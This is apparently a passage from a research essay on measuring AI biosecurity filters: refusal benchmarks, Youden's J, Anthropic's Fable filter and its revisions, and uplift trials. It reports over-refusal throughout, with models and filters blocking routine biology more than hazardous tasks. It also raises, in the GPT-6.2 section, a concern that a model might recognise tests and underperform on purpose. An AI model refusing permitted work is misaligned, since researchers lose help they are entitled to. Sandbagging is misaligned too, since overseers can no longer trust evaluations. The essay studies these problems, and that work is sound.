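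The researchers ran every task three times on 16 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that lets it work as an agent. Their refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most tasks of both kinds.

A cautious filter refuses a lot of harmless work, but it refuses a larger share of dangerous work, and these results don't show that difference. If a smoke alarm goes off on 40% of nights whether or not there is a fire, its owner learns nothing about fires from it, and making it sensitive enough to go off on 70% of both kinds of night would not help. If a filter refuses 40% of both harmless and dangerous requests, and 1 in 10,000 requests is dangerous, then 1 in 10,000 of the refused requests is dangerous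 too, so the company could do equally well by refusing 40% of requests at random.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measures this with Youden's J, a statistic first used for medical tests. J is the share of dangerous requests a system refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A system that refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 40% of harmless ones has a J of 0.5, so it is strict but informative. The smoke alarm has a J of 0. Most configurations in *BioSecBench-Refusal* would score below 0.

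Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 141 questions about designing proteins. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.79, although six other models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions. It was no better at catching the riskier requests and had become stricter mainly with harmless ones. J counts any refusal to work on a dangerous protein as correct, even though someone designing a molecule that binds to a toxin may be looking for an antidote.

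*BioSecBench-Refusal* is also deliberately hard. The experts avoided obvious warning words in the hazardous tasks, while the routine ones often contained words such as "pathogen". Filters would probably do better on a normal mix of requests. The routine tasks are not perfectly safe, and a company could reasonably block some of them, but blocking them more often than the hazardous ones is harder to defend.

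Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. The researchers conclude that the wording of a request triggered both kinds of refusal. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because it would also appear if some companies set stricter cut-offs than others. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence, since those tasks contained more of the alarming words.

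Most refusals came from strict filters that blocked tasks with little scrutiny, before the model had reasoned about them. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%.

To see whether more scrutiny would help, the researchers asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok models correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they were doing the work. This gain is small and rests on few cases because the filters still blocked so many tasks first. Telling a model to look for danger may also lead it to see danger in ordinary research. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of the routine tasks when it was judging them, in addition to the 40% that the filter blocked.

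The people who built this test have a stake in the subject. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of them, Patrick Boyle of the company American Wetware, who said of using the leading models for bioengineering in May 2026, "my daily experience is one of frustration". Their stake does not affect the counts, but it may have influenced which tasks the team thought a filter should allow.

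### BioTIER's two scores

BioTIER, which SecureBio also published in July 2026, uses direct questions that don't hide the danger. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 questions and sorted them into three tiers.

| Tier | Questions | What SecureBio recommends |
|---|---|---|
| The narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Refuse everyone |
| Dual-use research of concern | 149 | Refuse the public, answer verified researchers |
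| Harmless biology, including safe questions about risky topics | 144 | Answer everyone |

A model gets one score for the share of the first 398 questions it refuses and another for the share of the last 144 it answers. Each score is hard to interpret without the other, because a model that refused everything would get 100% on the first. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the Beam model a refusal score of 64.6%, the second highest of 13 models. This would be a respectable result if the model answered nearly all the harmless questions, but a poor one if it refused half of them.

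Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models and asked each question ten times. Refusal scores ran from 5.6% to 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal score and answered the smallest share of harmless questions, 76.3%. Its J would be about 0.73, far higher than any J in the test with concealed hazards. Filters and models seem to be fairly good at distinguishing an openly dangerous question from a harmless one, but they do much worse when the danger is hidden and the harmless work sounds alarming.

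The safe questions that the strictest models refused were mostly about risky topics, such as biosafety or the general subject of biological weapons. Anthropic's models were more likely than other companies' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. That makes sense if a company worries about hazardous ideas and not just detailed instructions, but students also ask conceptual questions.

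The four strictest models also answered some dangerous questions, and over 40% of these came from one high-risk theme, which the researchers do not identify. Most of the 52 models answered every question in that theme. Because the gap is so consistent, it seems to reflect a danger that experts already knew about but developers had not prepared their systems to recognise, more than a series of difficult judgements.

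Filters can also change after a model's release. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, a few weeks after the first test, and three had changed a lot.

| Model | Dangerous questions refused, first test | Dangerous questions refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

The share of harmless questions that these models answered changed by about two percentage points at most. Google had made Gemini much stricter with dangerous questions while barely changing how often it answered harmless ones, at least on this test. Google seems to have done this by adding a filter, because nearly all of Gemini's refusals now came from a filter and none had before. Tightening a cut-off instead would normally have increased false positives.

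SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless questions on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5, while still refusing about 99% of the dangerous ones. Even after this large improvement, the score was well below the worst result in SecureBio's July paper, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which could still describe over-refusal as "a minority failure mode". Over the same autumn, Grok 4.7's refusal rate on the dangerous questions fell from 88.5% to about 80%, and it answered slightly more of the harmless ones.

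BioTIER counts refusals but does not measure what users lose from them. Refusing to explain how soap works on viruses and refusing to help with a vaccine would each count as one error. Marshall and colleagues plan to study what scientists lose through over-refusal, which would help estimate *b*, the benefit of an answer in the earlier calculation.

### Anthropic's filter on Fable 5

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, so the low score reflects a policy that began with Fable 5 in June. The company's earlier filters blocked only a narrow range of questions related to biological weapons. Fable 5's filter instead sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, then Opus 4.8.

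Anthropic gave two reasons for the change when it launched Fable 5. It was worried about well-resourced attackers who might want help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. As evidence of the second, it described a test in which models predicted how changes to a type of virus used to deliver gene therapy would affect the virus's outer shell. They did better than specialised protein models, and they could not have looked up the answers because the results were unpublished. Anthropic was thus stricter partly because its models could correctly predict new findings, though it applied the stricter filter to established biology as well.

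pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a quick backlash and quoted Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Critics were angry about both the hidden limits on AI research that Goldman reported and the use of a weaker model to answer biology questions. Anthropic said from the start that it would tell users whenever the weaker model answered.

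The fallback also made Fable harder to test. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so independent testers had to search the logs for the tasks Opus 4.8 had done. A tester who counted only refusals would have missed these cases and concluded that the filter was more lenient than it was.

On August 7, Anthropic announced the revised filter that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic reports that it then checked that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

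In August, Anthropic said that biology fallbacks overall had fallen by 85%. The next month, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gave the same figure for fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions can be right only if elementary questions made up nearly all the fallbacks, or if fallbacks for other biology fell by about as much. The first is more likely, since Anthropic kept diverting professional research. The 85% doesn't show how many harmless requests the filter still blocks, because a fall from 100% to 15% and a fall from 10% to 1.5% are both reductions of 85%.

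| Date in 2026 | Version | What happened to biology requests |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Most went to a weaker model |
| August 7 | Fable 5, revised filter | Most health and educational questions got through; virology, toxicology and molecular design did not |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Life-science research and development still went to Opus models |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | Strong biology safeguards remained; biomedical researchers could apply for Mythos |

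Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still directs researchers to trusted access, but false positives have continued to fall since Fable 5.1, according to the new model's documentation, which SecureBio quotes. That decline fits the jump in Opus 5.5's score.

### Why a small average can hide a high rate

The error rates of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers look very small by comparison. The first version raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, and Anthropic measured a rate of 0.05% for the newer one over a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even for Fable 5, Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback on any topic.

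These figures do not contradict the tests on biology, because they are averages over everyone. Suppose specialists send a share *s* of all harmless requests, and the filter refuses a share *r* of theirs and a share *q* of everyone else's. The overall refusal rate is then

*s·r* + (1−*s*)*·q*

If *q* is 0, the specialists get all the false positives, and *r* is the overall rate divided by *s*. The table shows the highest *r* consistent with the published overall rates, with the 0.38-point rise treated as a refusal rate.

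| Specialists' share of harmless requests | Highest possible refusal rate for specialists if the overall rate is 0.38% | If the overall rate is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 38% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 100% |

If virologists sent 1 in every 2,000 harmless requests, a filter could refuse all of their requests and still have an error rate of only 0.05%. Wybitul's upper estimate was that 0.85% of queries concern pathogens. If the whole 0.38-point rise fell on a group of queries that size, the filter would refuse about 45% of them. These are upper limits, and the true rates could be much lower.

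Averaging is only part of the explanation. The Constitutional Classifiers covered a much narrower range of content than Fable's filter, so they should have blocked fewer biologists anyway. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to publish false-positive rates for each field, such as virology or enzyme design.

A company that watches only the overall rate also has little reason to help specialists first, because it can improve the figure faster by fixing mistaken refusals of common questions. The August revision of Fable's filter did roughly that, although Anthropic had a safety reason for leaving professional research until later.

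### Tests on known science

All of these tests use science that is already known. Each routine task in *BioSecBench-Refusal* cites a published work in which it would have been relevant. The proteins in Weidener and colleagues' test come from public databases, and many of BioTIER's harmless questions are about general or widely known facts. A filter's false-positive rate on unpublished research could be quite different.

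The rate of over-refusal could be higher for novel work than for established work, because a classifier has no examples of the new work and a model may recognise a published study and treat it as legitimate. The rate could also be lower. If filters mostly react to alarming words, they may allow a question about an unknown enzyme that digests plastic and block one about a virus that scientists have studied for a century. The results so far suggest that a request's wording and field matter a great deal, but they don't show whether novelty also matters.

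BioTIER comes closest to measuring novelty, but it measures only how unusual the requests are. Its developers used language models to rate each question for "creativity", meaning how unusual or imaginative it was. The dangerous questions were generally more creative than the harmless ones. A filter that refused unusual questions could therefore do fairly well on BioTIER without recognising danger.

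No published benchmark appears to vary novelty while holding danger fixed. Weidener and colleagues do the reverse. They wrote their questions in sets of three that ask for the same kind of work on a harmless protein, a riskier one and a dangerous one. A test of novelty could borrow this design but keep the danger the same in all three versions:

1. a request about something well known, such as an enzyme in every washing powder;
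2. the same request about something published but obscure;
3. the same request about something unpublished.

Experts would rate the danger of each version without knowing which was which, and the testers would drop any set whose ratings differed. The versions would need similar wording and length, and the testers would have to run them on the same day because companies keep changing their filters. The obscure version would help separate two senses of "new", unfamiliar to the filter and never published. If a filter refused the obscure and unpublished versions equally often, and the well-known one less often, it would be reacting to unfamiliar content (distribution shift) and not to whether anyone had published it.

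Suppose the testers compare 200 well-known requests with their unpublished counterparts, and the filter treats both versions the same way in 150 pairs. In 40 pairs it refuses only the unpublished version, and in 10 only the well-known one. The refusal rate is then 15 percentage points higher for the unpublished requests ((40 − 10)/200). If novelty made no difference, the 50 disagreements should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would happen by chance less than once in 40,000 tries.

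Scientists would have to provide unpublished results for such a test, as they did for OpenAI's Bio-Probe and Anthropic's gene therapy test. Measuring how often a filter misses new dangers is harder, because someone would have to write down the kind of content the filter is meant to prevent. A company could use a harmless substitute. For example, it could train a copy of its classifier to block recipes that contain nuts, then ask pastry chefs to invent new nut recipes and count how many get through.

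## What tests of uplift show for known and new threats

Blocking an answer prevents harm only if the answer would have helped someone cause it. Uplift studies try to measure that help, and they are the best evidence on the last of the four factual questions, whether AI helps more with new threats than with known ones.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a chatbot helps beginners tune a piano. It recruits 200 people who have never tuned one and splits them at random, so that neither group starts out more musical. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use the chatbot. A professional tuner who doesn't know who used what then judges the pianos. If 20 people succeed without the chatbot and 30 with it, the measured uplift is ten percentage points. Even with 200 people, that result could be luck, because the data fit anything from a slight disadvantage to a gain of about 22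 points.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a safer proxy task that calls for similar skills. Most early studies used written work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four of them. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 found no statistically significant advantage from using AI models over the internet alone. A smaller study had reached alarming conclusions, but it had no internet-only group, so it could not show that the models had added anything.

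Those studies mostly tested GPT-4 and models of its generation. In Anthropic's later trials, biodefence experts rated plans written with Claude 4 models much higher than plans written with the internet alone, and found substantially fewer critical failures in the Claude-assisted plans. But a good plan is only the start of a long process, and Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies.

### Novices at a computer

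In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task, either with AI or without it. Participants with AI could consult several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers.

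Novices were much more accurate with AI. After adjustment, their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. The headline result says they were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a right answer are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

The novices with AI did better than the internet group on seven of the eight benchmarks. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

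On the eighth benchmark, a long virology problem, the novices with AI averaged 53% and the internet group 58%, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that explained the central method, and they suspect this removed the models' advantage, since nobody had to search for the paper. If they are right, uplift depended on how available the information was, as the argument for stricter treatment assumes. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from a single benchmark and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

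The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On one molecular biology test, the models averaged 49% and the novices 25%. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use AI better, even if the models stay the same.

Novices were also bad at knowing when they were right. When they said they were completely certain of an answer, those with AI were correct only about 45% of the time, and those in the internet group about 35%. Such misplaced certainty could waste a month in a laboratory.

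### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest controlled trial of this kind in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that represent skills used in advanced work with viruses. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. All participants had safety training and a four-hour lesson on using language models, but no instruction in the tasks. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

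The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Almost nobody did.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The result is good evidence against the large uplift that the forecasters expected, but weak evidence that there was no uplift.

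The AI group did better on other measures. On the core task that most people managed, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 individual steps, when each step was compared separately. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

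The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. But the models it tested are now well over a year old, and no later controlled laboratory trial appears to have been published. Earlier trials had ten participants or fewer. Anthropic saw no uplift in its 2024 pilot, which had eight participants, though even those without AI did surprisingly well at the fairly basic tasks.

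### Why knowledge tests and laboratory work disagree

Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A post by one of the trial's authors, published by METR (2026), describes the trial as a test of whether such scores translate into practical help for a novice, and on the main measure they did not.

Part of the explanation is that experts write benchmark questions, so they have already noticed what matters and described it in the right technical terms. A beginner looking at a cloudy flask may not know that the cloudiness is the problem or what to call it. Beginners also struggle to recognise wrong answers, which the models often gave in one task of the trial. People with AI asked for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

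Some skills are also easier to learn by copying someone than by reading. Both the group with AI and the group without it rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, the group with AI came to think it was helping them less, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Some tests of knowledge reveal more about practical work than others. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that in one widely used set of questions, models must find errors that the test's developers deliberately put into public protocols. An attacker could look up the correct version. The virology test on which o3 did well is more relevant because it covers practical knowledge that people seldom write down.

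Finally, a trial that measures only whether people finish a project with several steps can miss help with one of them. Suppose the three core tasks had independent success rates of 55%, 30% and 40%. About 6.6% of people would complete all three. If AI raised only the first rate, to 69%, 8.3% would finish. A trial would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. The final result won't change much unless the model helps with the hardest step, which for a novice may be manual.

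### Testing for something nobody has made

Testing whether AI helps people design a new kind of weapon is harder than testing whether it helps with a known one, because there is no established correct answer to grade against. A direct trial would also need many of the world's best specialists, working with and without AI, and success would be dangerous because it would produce a design for a new weapon. Companies therefore rely on expert judgement and on harmless tasks that seem to need similar abilities.

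Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, which concerns whether a model can stand in for a rare specialist on a well-funded team. Anthropic already treated the model as able to give significant help with known weapons. It based the conclusion about novel weapons mainly on the findings of experts who questioned the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and sense of its own accuracy too weak.

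Outside reviewers who studied the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not meet the threshold, but they were unhappy with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If a model would give decisive help to 30% of the experts who might question it, the chance that none of three randomly chosen experts would get such help is 0.7³, or 34%. With ten experts, it is about 3%. Three real experts provide more information than this calculation assumes, because they give detailed opinions instead of a yes or no, but they may also share blind spots.

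The reviewers also thought one automated test might have underestimated Mythos. The test compared the model with human specialists on a design task, and the reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the resources. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to show how the score changed when the model could use more computing power. They pointed out that Anthropic had let outsiders examine a near-final version of the model for some other risks, but had disclosed no such check for chemical and biological risks.

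A model that misses the threshold because it cannot replace a specialist could still save her a month of work or rule out some of her worse ideas. A verdict on one model also may not hold for its successor. Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better at designing proteins from scratch, though this alone does not show that it has reached the threshold.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 fits the same pattern. The company rated it High in biology, for help with known threats, but not Critical. Mowshowitz describes slight declines on the tests for High and small net progress on those for Critical. He doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating but isn't certain. One of his worries is that a model could recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which would make a low score weaker evidence of safety.

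The most direct test for new threats used two leading experts in pandemic science. According to Turner, who quotes OpenAI's account, they tried to draw sensitive ideas about existing and novel threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. OpenAI kept the details secret but published the experts' overall verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". The model had trouble combining known concepts into anything creative or new.

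The two experts' verdict suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra is unlikely to give an amateur an idea for a new threat. OpenAI had told them to ask short, open-ended questions, as somebody without specialist knowledge might when looking for an idea to pursue. The verdict leaves more doubt about how far the model could develop a specialist's half-formed idea. OpenAI's Critical threshold is mainly about what a model can do for an expert, who would arrive with her own ideas and push the model much harder. Expert guidance made a large difference in Esvelt's small study of mirror life.

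OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench uses harmless tasks to test whether a model can invent computational methods for biology. Each method has to predict results that the model has not seen, so even a new method can be checked against known answers. Grading accuracy and novelty separately is useful because a standard textbook method might predict very well without showing any creativity, while a bizarre one might be original but useless. Only a method that is both accurate and new suggests the ability OpenAI is worried about.

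The accuracy grade is more trustworthy than the novelty grade, because an old method with a new name could earn a high novelty grade. It is also uncertain how well inventiveness in prediction carries over to inventing a threat.

Bio-Probe, OpenAI's test of how well models predict the outcomes of experiments, uses real unpublished results and so avoids the problem of grading novelty. But it has only 21 results, so if a model predicted 15 correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50%, no better than a coin toss, to 86%.

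OpenAI also commissioned Sequitur Research to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work without further human guidance. The test is relevant to the other route to Critical, in which a model works alone. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, and OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

### SecureBio's findings

OpenAI let outsiders test GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change". On the virology troubleshooting test, an early version with the biology classifiers switched off scored about 61%, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. The expert baseline is about 22%. The new model improved modestly on a test about human pathogens but did worse on one about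 molecular biology and one about highly specialised knowledge.

In another kind of test, the model had to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers that described them. A version without safeguards scored between 78% and 107%, and in some cases its tool beat the published one. This test is close to the opposite of EUREKA-Bench, because somebody had already invented the method. SecureBio's results are therefore strong evidence that the model knows a great deal and can reproduce what others have done, but weaker evidence about whether it can invent a threat.

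SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after getting access. In that time it also found that the early version had largely stopped refusing one kind of dangerous request when the classifiers were off, and OpenAI changed the model before release. This makes the outside reviewers' complaint about Mythos 5.1 look more serious, since even a short independent check found an important problem.

### Known and new threats compared

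The evidence about known threats comes from trials comparing people who did a task with AI to people who did it without. The trials have flaws, but another team could repeat them with more participants or newer models to see whether the results hold. The evidence about new threats has no control group. It consists mostly of a few experts' opinions, some of which are secret for good reasons, and scores on tasks that may not resemble real threats.

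The large trials tested novices, while the thresholds for novel weapons concern well-funded teams and experts. Some critics of the laboratory trial argue that help for experts matters more and will come sooner, because experts can already do the manual work that most of the novices failed at. If they are right, the trial's modest result would be little reassurance about new threats.

For a fairer comparison, researchers could give biologists only harmless problems, some with published solutions and some without, and measure their success with and without AI. Suppose AI raised the success rate from 50% to 60% on problems with published solutions and from 5% to 15% on those without. The gain would be 10 percentage points in both cases, even though the success rate would triple on the new problems and rise by only a fifth on the others. Percentage points matter more for a filter, because expected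 harm depends on how much an answer adds to the chance of a disaster.

Without such a comparison, supporters of stricter treatment cannot cite measured uplift for their main claim. Both companies have concluded that their models give serious help with known weapons but have not reached the level the companies set for new ones. Taken at face value, these conclusions support strict filters on some well-documented topics more than on unfamiliar proteins. Supporters of stricter treatment can answer that the tests for new threats are too weak to rule much out and that the next model may reach that level. That is a reason to be cautious with each new model until somebody has tested it properly, and to spend more on the tests.

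People who favour leniency have better evidence. Hundreds of the proteins that Claude and GPT-6 designed bound to their targets, whereas two experts looking for new threats were unimpressed. But anyone can order and test a harmless protein, and no responsible company would build a dangerous one to see whether it worked. Evidence of benefit will therefore accumulate faster than evidence of harm, even if the actual benefit and harm are equal.

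The results best fit the third position, because how much help people got depended heavily on the task, what they could already find and their hands-on skills. A filter based only on whether content is new would miss most of this. Still, none of these studies tested whether checking a user's identity or institution predicts how much dangerous help they would get from a model. A credential shows that someone has the laboratory skills that most of the novices lacked. Trusted access therefore gives the most capable help to the people who could do the most with it, which makes a mistake about their intentions more serious.
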